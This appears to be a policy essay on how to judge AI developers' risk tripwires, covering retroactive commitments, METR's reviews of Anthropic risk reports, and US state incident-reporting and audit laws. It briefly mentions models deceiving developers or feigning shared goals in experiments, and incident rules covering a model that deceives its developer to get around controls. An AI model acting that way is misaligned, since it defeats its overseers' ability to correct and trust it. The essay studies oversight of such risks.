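Some people who think companies have raised the threshold for acting on AI risks propose "retroactive if-then commitments". Developers would act as though they had written tripwires several years ago and take whatever measures they would have promised then. Someone in 2020 might well have said that developers should pause if a model appeared to deceive them or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done such things, at least in experiments. Supporters therefore think developers should pause until safety researchers agree on what to do and the companies have done it. They don't much mind whether a model strictly met the old condition, because they think developers should pause if a model looks potentially dangerous.

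People get used to each new capability as it arrives, so one strength of the proposal is that its list would be written beforehand and would not change as their expectations change.

Nobody wrote the list of tripwires in advance. Whoever draws it up now knows which capabilities have appeared and can fill it with conditions that models have already met. This is the same mistake as choosing a crisis indicator after the crisis, and hindsight could bias the list unintentionally. A fair reconstruction would also include old fears that came true without much harm following, and count them as false alarms.

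Another objection is that developers have learned since 2020 which capabilities matter, so old tripwires would make them act on outdated threat models. Supporters of the old tripwires can fairly ask what developers learned. If they learned only that nothing terrible has happened so far, that is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Evaluators can use real, dated commitments instead of invented ones. They could check every new model against each past version of its developer's policy and publish the results side by side. For Astra, the 2023 rules would require OpenAI to state a score after safeguards. For Anthropic's models, the rules from before February 2026 would raise the question of whether to pause. A company might have good reasons for answering differently today, but it would have to explain them.

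### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Most of the evidence about these tripwires comes from the companies themselves, so outside reviews matter. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, on different terms.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report, which judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the risk that models might act against their developer's intentions. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models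 were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

If a year passes without a disaster, Anthropic's "low risk" assessment will look correct, but limited capabilities would produce the same result as good safeguards. The year is therefore no evidence that the safeguards work, and it gives little reassurance about more capable models.

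The November assessment went much deeper, with wide access to unpublished data, but outsiders saw less of the evidence behind it. METR could state its main conclusions freely, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, since publishing the secrets of faster AI research would add to the risk that the threshold is about, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's conclusions.

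METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a later check is possible. Anthropic could deposit the redacted material with a third party and release it after two or three years, when competitors would gain little from it. An evaluator could then see whether the evidence supported a crossing in July, in October or in neither month.

### What incident reports and audits could add

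New state laws in the United States will make part of this record a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the passage METR quotes. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

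Incident reports provide evidence about whether capability leads to harm. They could give evaluators a dated list of events that companies must report, including embarrassing ones. The list's usefulness depends heavily on what counts as an incident. California's definition covers deaths or injuries after a model's weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it, and harm from an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI, and even then its classification could be disputed.

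A list limited to such serious events may stay empty for years. If five companies reported nothing for two years, each company's yearly chance of a reportable incident could still be as high as 26%. States that want to know whether tripwires work should also collect near misses, as the American nuclear regulator does, and record the model's rating and the safeguards running at the time.

California's reports are also confidential. The state will publish only an anonymous yearly summary, so readers can't link an incident to a tripwire. For each incident, evaluators would need at least the model's rating, the date the incident began and the date the developer noticed it. The legal deadline runs only from the date of discovery. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers shows how far apart the two dates can be.

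Audits are better suited to the other steps. An auditor could check whether the developer ran its tests on schedule, when a score first passed the alert level, and whether the promised safeguards were working. Auditors who visit once a year would have to read the logs for the whole year, since an eleven-month gap can open and close between visits.

Auditors could also hold forecasts that companies won't publish. If a developer had to give its auditor a dated probability each time it tested a model against a threshold, including when it raised no alarm, the auditor could later score all the forecasts and publish only the result. A developer that tests ten models a year against five thresholds would produce 50 forecasts, far fewer than Mandel and Barnes had, and many would be closely related.
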